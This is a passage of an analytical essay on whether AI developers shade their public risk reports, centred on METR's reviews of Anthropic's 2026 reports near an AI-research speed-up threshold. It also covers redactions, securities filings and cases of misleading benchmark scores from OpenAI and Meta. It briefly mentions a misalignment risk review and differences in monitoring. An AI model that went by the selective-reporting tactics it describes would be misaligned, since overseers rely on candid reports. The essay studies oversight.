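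In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, a sceptical reader given a vague but true statement assumes the worst figure it allows. Such a reader would have taken "less than 2" to mean 2, which is almost exactly what METR's calculation implied.

The wording could have innocent explanations. The policy sets a threshold at 2, so it is natural to report whether the company is above or below it. The writer may also have been condensing a long and careful discussion. Both a developer that only wanted to stay below a threshold and one that was honestly below it would write something like this.

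### Which speed-up to measure

Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This factor of 2 refers to the pace of progress on well-specified tasks, not to how fast staff work.

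Both figures could be roughly right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model in which research depends equally on labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

research output = √(labour × computing power).

If AI makes staff four times as productive but computing power stays the same, output only doubles. Progress also depends on larger training runs as well as better algorithms. Cotra estimates that algorithms might have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, which would require four to nine times as much effective labour. The speed-up that staff notice in their own work should therefore be several times larger than the speed-up in their models' abilities.

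A developer that wanted a low figure could report the pace of overall progress, while one that wanted to impress investors could report how much faster its staff feel they work. Neither figure would be false, but an overseer can prevent developers from choosing whichever suits them by specifying the measure before anyone knows the result.

The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz, it was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card and rose to about 1.9 when METR included newer models that the company used internally. Someone who looked only at the released models could reasonably have seen a single jump and no lasting change in pace. The public evidence was accurate but left out the most informative observations.

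Even with better access, METR's estimate was imprecise. Brinsa reports that a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised the team. The main calculation used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, and gave a speed-up of 1.9. Uncertainty in the scores alone gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later increase look larger.

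The cause of the speed-up adds to the uncertainty. METR thought AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase by October. If the pace of progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it from 1 to 1.8 times the earlier pace. That crosses the threshold if AI only has to explain most of the doubling, but not if it has to explain all of it. A company could defend "just below" or "just above" with the same data, and it would have an incentive to choose the more convenient answer.

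### From the risk report to the stock market

Anthropic's position changed quickly in November. Cotra reports that the company said in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 5 METR published its findings, which Scripps News reported to a wider audience in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it.

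On November 10 Anthropic amended its filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

That wording doesn't contradict the August report. The policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones, and the August report covered only the period up to July 15. Research may have sped up further by November. But if a company had privately estimated its speed-up at just below 2 in August, with models still improving, readers could have expected it to discuss how soon it would pass 2. A speed-up of 1.95 growing at 5% a month would reach 2 in about two weeks.

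The amendment came five days after METR's report, and METR may deserve some of the credit. But Anthropic had already said that it might soon meet the threshold, and drafts of securities filings often change as a listing approaches. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have made the same amendment without METR.

The audience may have mattered too. American securities law can hold a company liable for an important misstatement in its listing documents even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. For a company of Anthropic's size, the possible losses are far larger than the $1 million maximum under California's AI law. In the earlier models' terms, c is higher in a securities filing than in a risk report, so one would expect a company to be more forthcoming in the filing.

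Investors' interests point in the same direction, because although they might welcome faster research, they would also want to know about a threshold that could bring new safeguards or attract regulators. Companies also have a reason to list every risk they can think of, since investors who were warned find it harder to complain later. The filing could therefore have leaned towards warning and the risk report towards reassurance, so reading both is probably safer than relying on either one.

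### What the public still can't see

METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

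Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

The explanation for the redactions is plausible. A developer that had found a way to double its pace would want to keep the method from its rivals, and overseers worried about a race might want that too. But the redactions also remove evidence that would make outsiders more worried, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer made them for commercial reasons or to keep the estimated risk low.

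METR's account is some evidence against the second possibility. METR had seen the redacted evidence and still reported a doubling, so Anthropic didn't use its control over the evidence to suppress that conclusion. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, which suggests that an unredacted version would have been more persuasive but might not have established the exact speed-up.

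### Other developers' scores

METR's reviews contain more about Anthropic than about any other developer because Anthropic publishes long risk reports and has let METR compare them with private evidence. The reviews don't show that Anthropic's reports are less accurate than other companies', since reviewers have few claims to contradict when a developer publishes little.

Published test scores can be compared for more companies, and they give some idea of how developers behave when a high score benefits them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, tested the version released in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. The two tests used different sets of problems and different versions of the model, and OpenAI may also have used more computing power per question.

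Meta had a similar problem that month with Llama 4 Maverick. A version tuned for conversation came second on a popular ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers. The version Meta released came 32nd when the ranking's organisers added it. Meta had labelled the tuned version experimental, so again the published score was genuine but misleading about the model people could use.

These cases concern capability, where the temptation is to report too high a figure, whereas in the Anthropic case it was to report a low one. In all three, the developer could defend its statement, and outsiders found the problem by asking which model, version or measure it referred to.

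A government institute could make such comparisons routinely. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it mainly compared them with American models rather than with DeepSeek's published scores. For checking risk reports, it would be more useful to repeat a developer's tests for dangerous abilities and see whether the results were consistently higher than the published ones. The institute would have to use the same version of the model and as much computing power as the developer did. Otherwise, a difference in results would be weak evidence about the developer's honesty.

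### Why a gap doesn't reveal its cause

The table brings together METR's verdicts on the two risk reports.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | Verdict on the conclusion | Verdict on the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | Very low risk | Agreed | Inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Low risk | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
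| November 2026, automated research | Low risk, threshold not crossed | Agreed on the risk, but thought the threshold might have been crossed | Understated the speed-up |

METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk every time, which is evidence against any large understatement. But a word such as "low" is fairly easy to agree on, because two people could both use it while one put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 10,000. METR disagreed most clearly where Anthropic had given a number.

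METR could detect shading near the threshold only because it could compare the public wording with a private estimate. Without that estimate, a reader would have had to look for a pattern across many reports, as researchers in Gujarat did when they found too many pollution readings just below the limit. Few AI developers publish numerical risk estimates, and those that do publish them only a few times a year, so collecting enough to reveal a pattern could take a very long time.

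The difference between the two versions doesn't show what anyone intended, because a cautious lawyer, a hurried editor or an executive who wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could have written the same sentence. To find out which explanation is right, an investigator would need the drafts and the comments on them, and even those might show only that several people preferred the shorter wording.

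It is even harder to show that a developer was responding to an overseer's discount. The best evidence would be a change in reporting after the discount changed while the true risk stayed constant. METR made its scepticism clear in its May criticism, and Anthropic published its next report in August, but the company had newer models by then, so the true risk may have changed too. If the true risk had risen by 2 and the reported risk by 1, the new report would look more candid than the last one, even though it understated the risk by 1 more.

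Comparing public and private versions of the same report avoids this problem, because the true risk is the same in both. Two differences are known, one about monitoring and one about the speed of research, and in both cases the public version was more reassuring. But unlike METR, public readers can't check the claims, they include competitors and investors, and some may be more sceptical. Any of these factors could explain why the public version was more reassuring.

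An overseer could separate some of these causes by asking developers to record numerical estimates with a third party before writing the public text. The overseer could then announce different discounts for different kinds of risk and check whether the gap between recorded and published estimates grew where the discount was larger. Developers that knew about the comparison might skew the recorded estimates too, so the third party would also need the working notes behind them.
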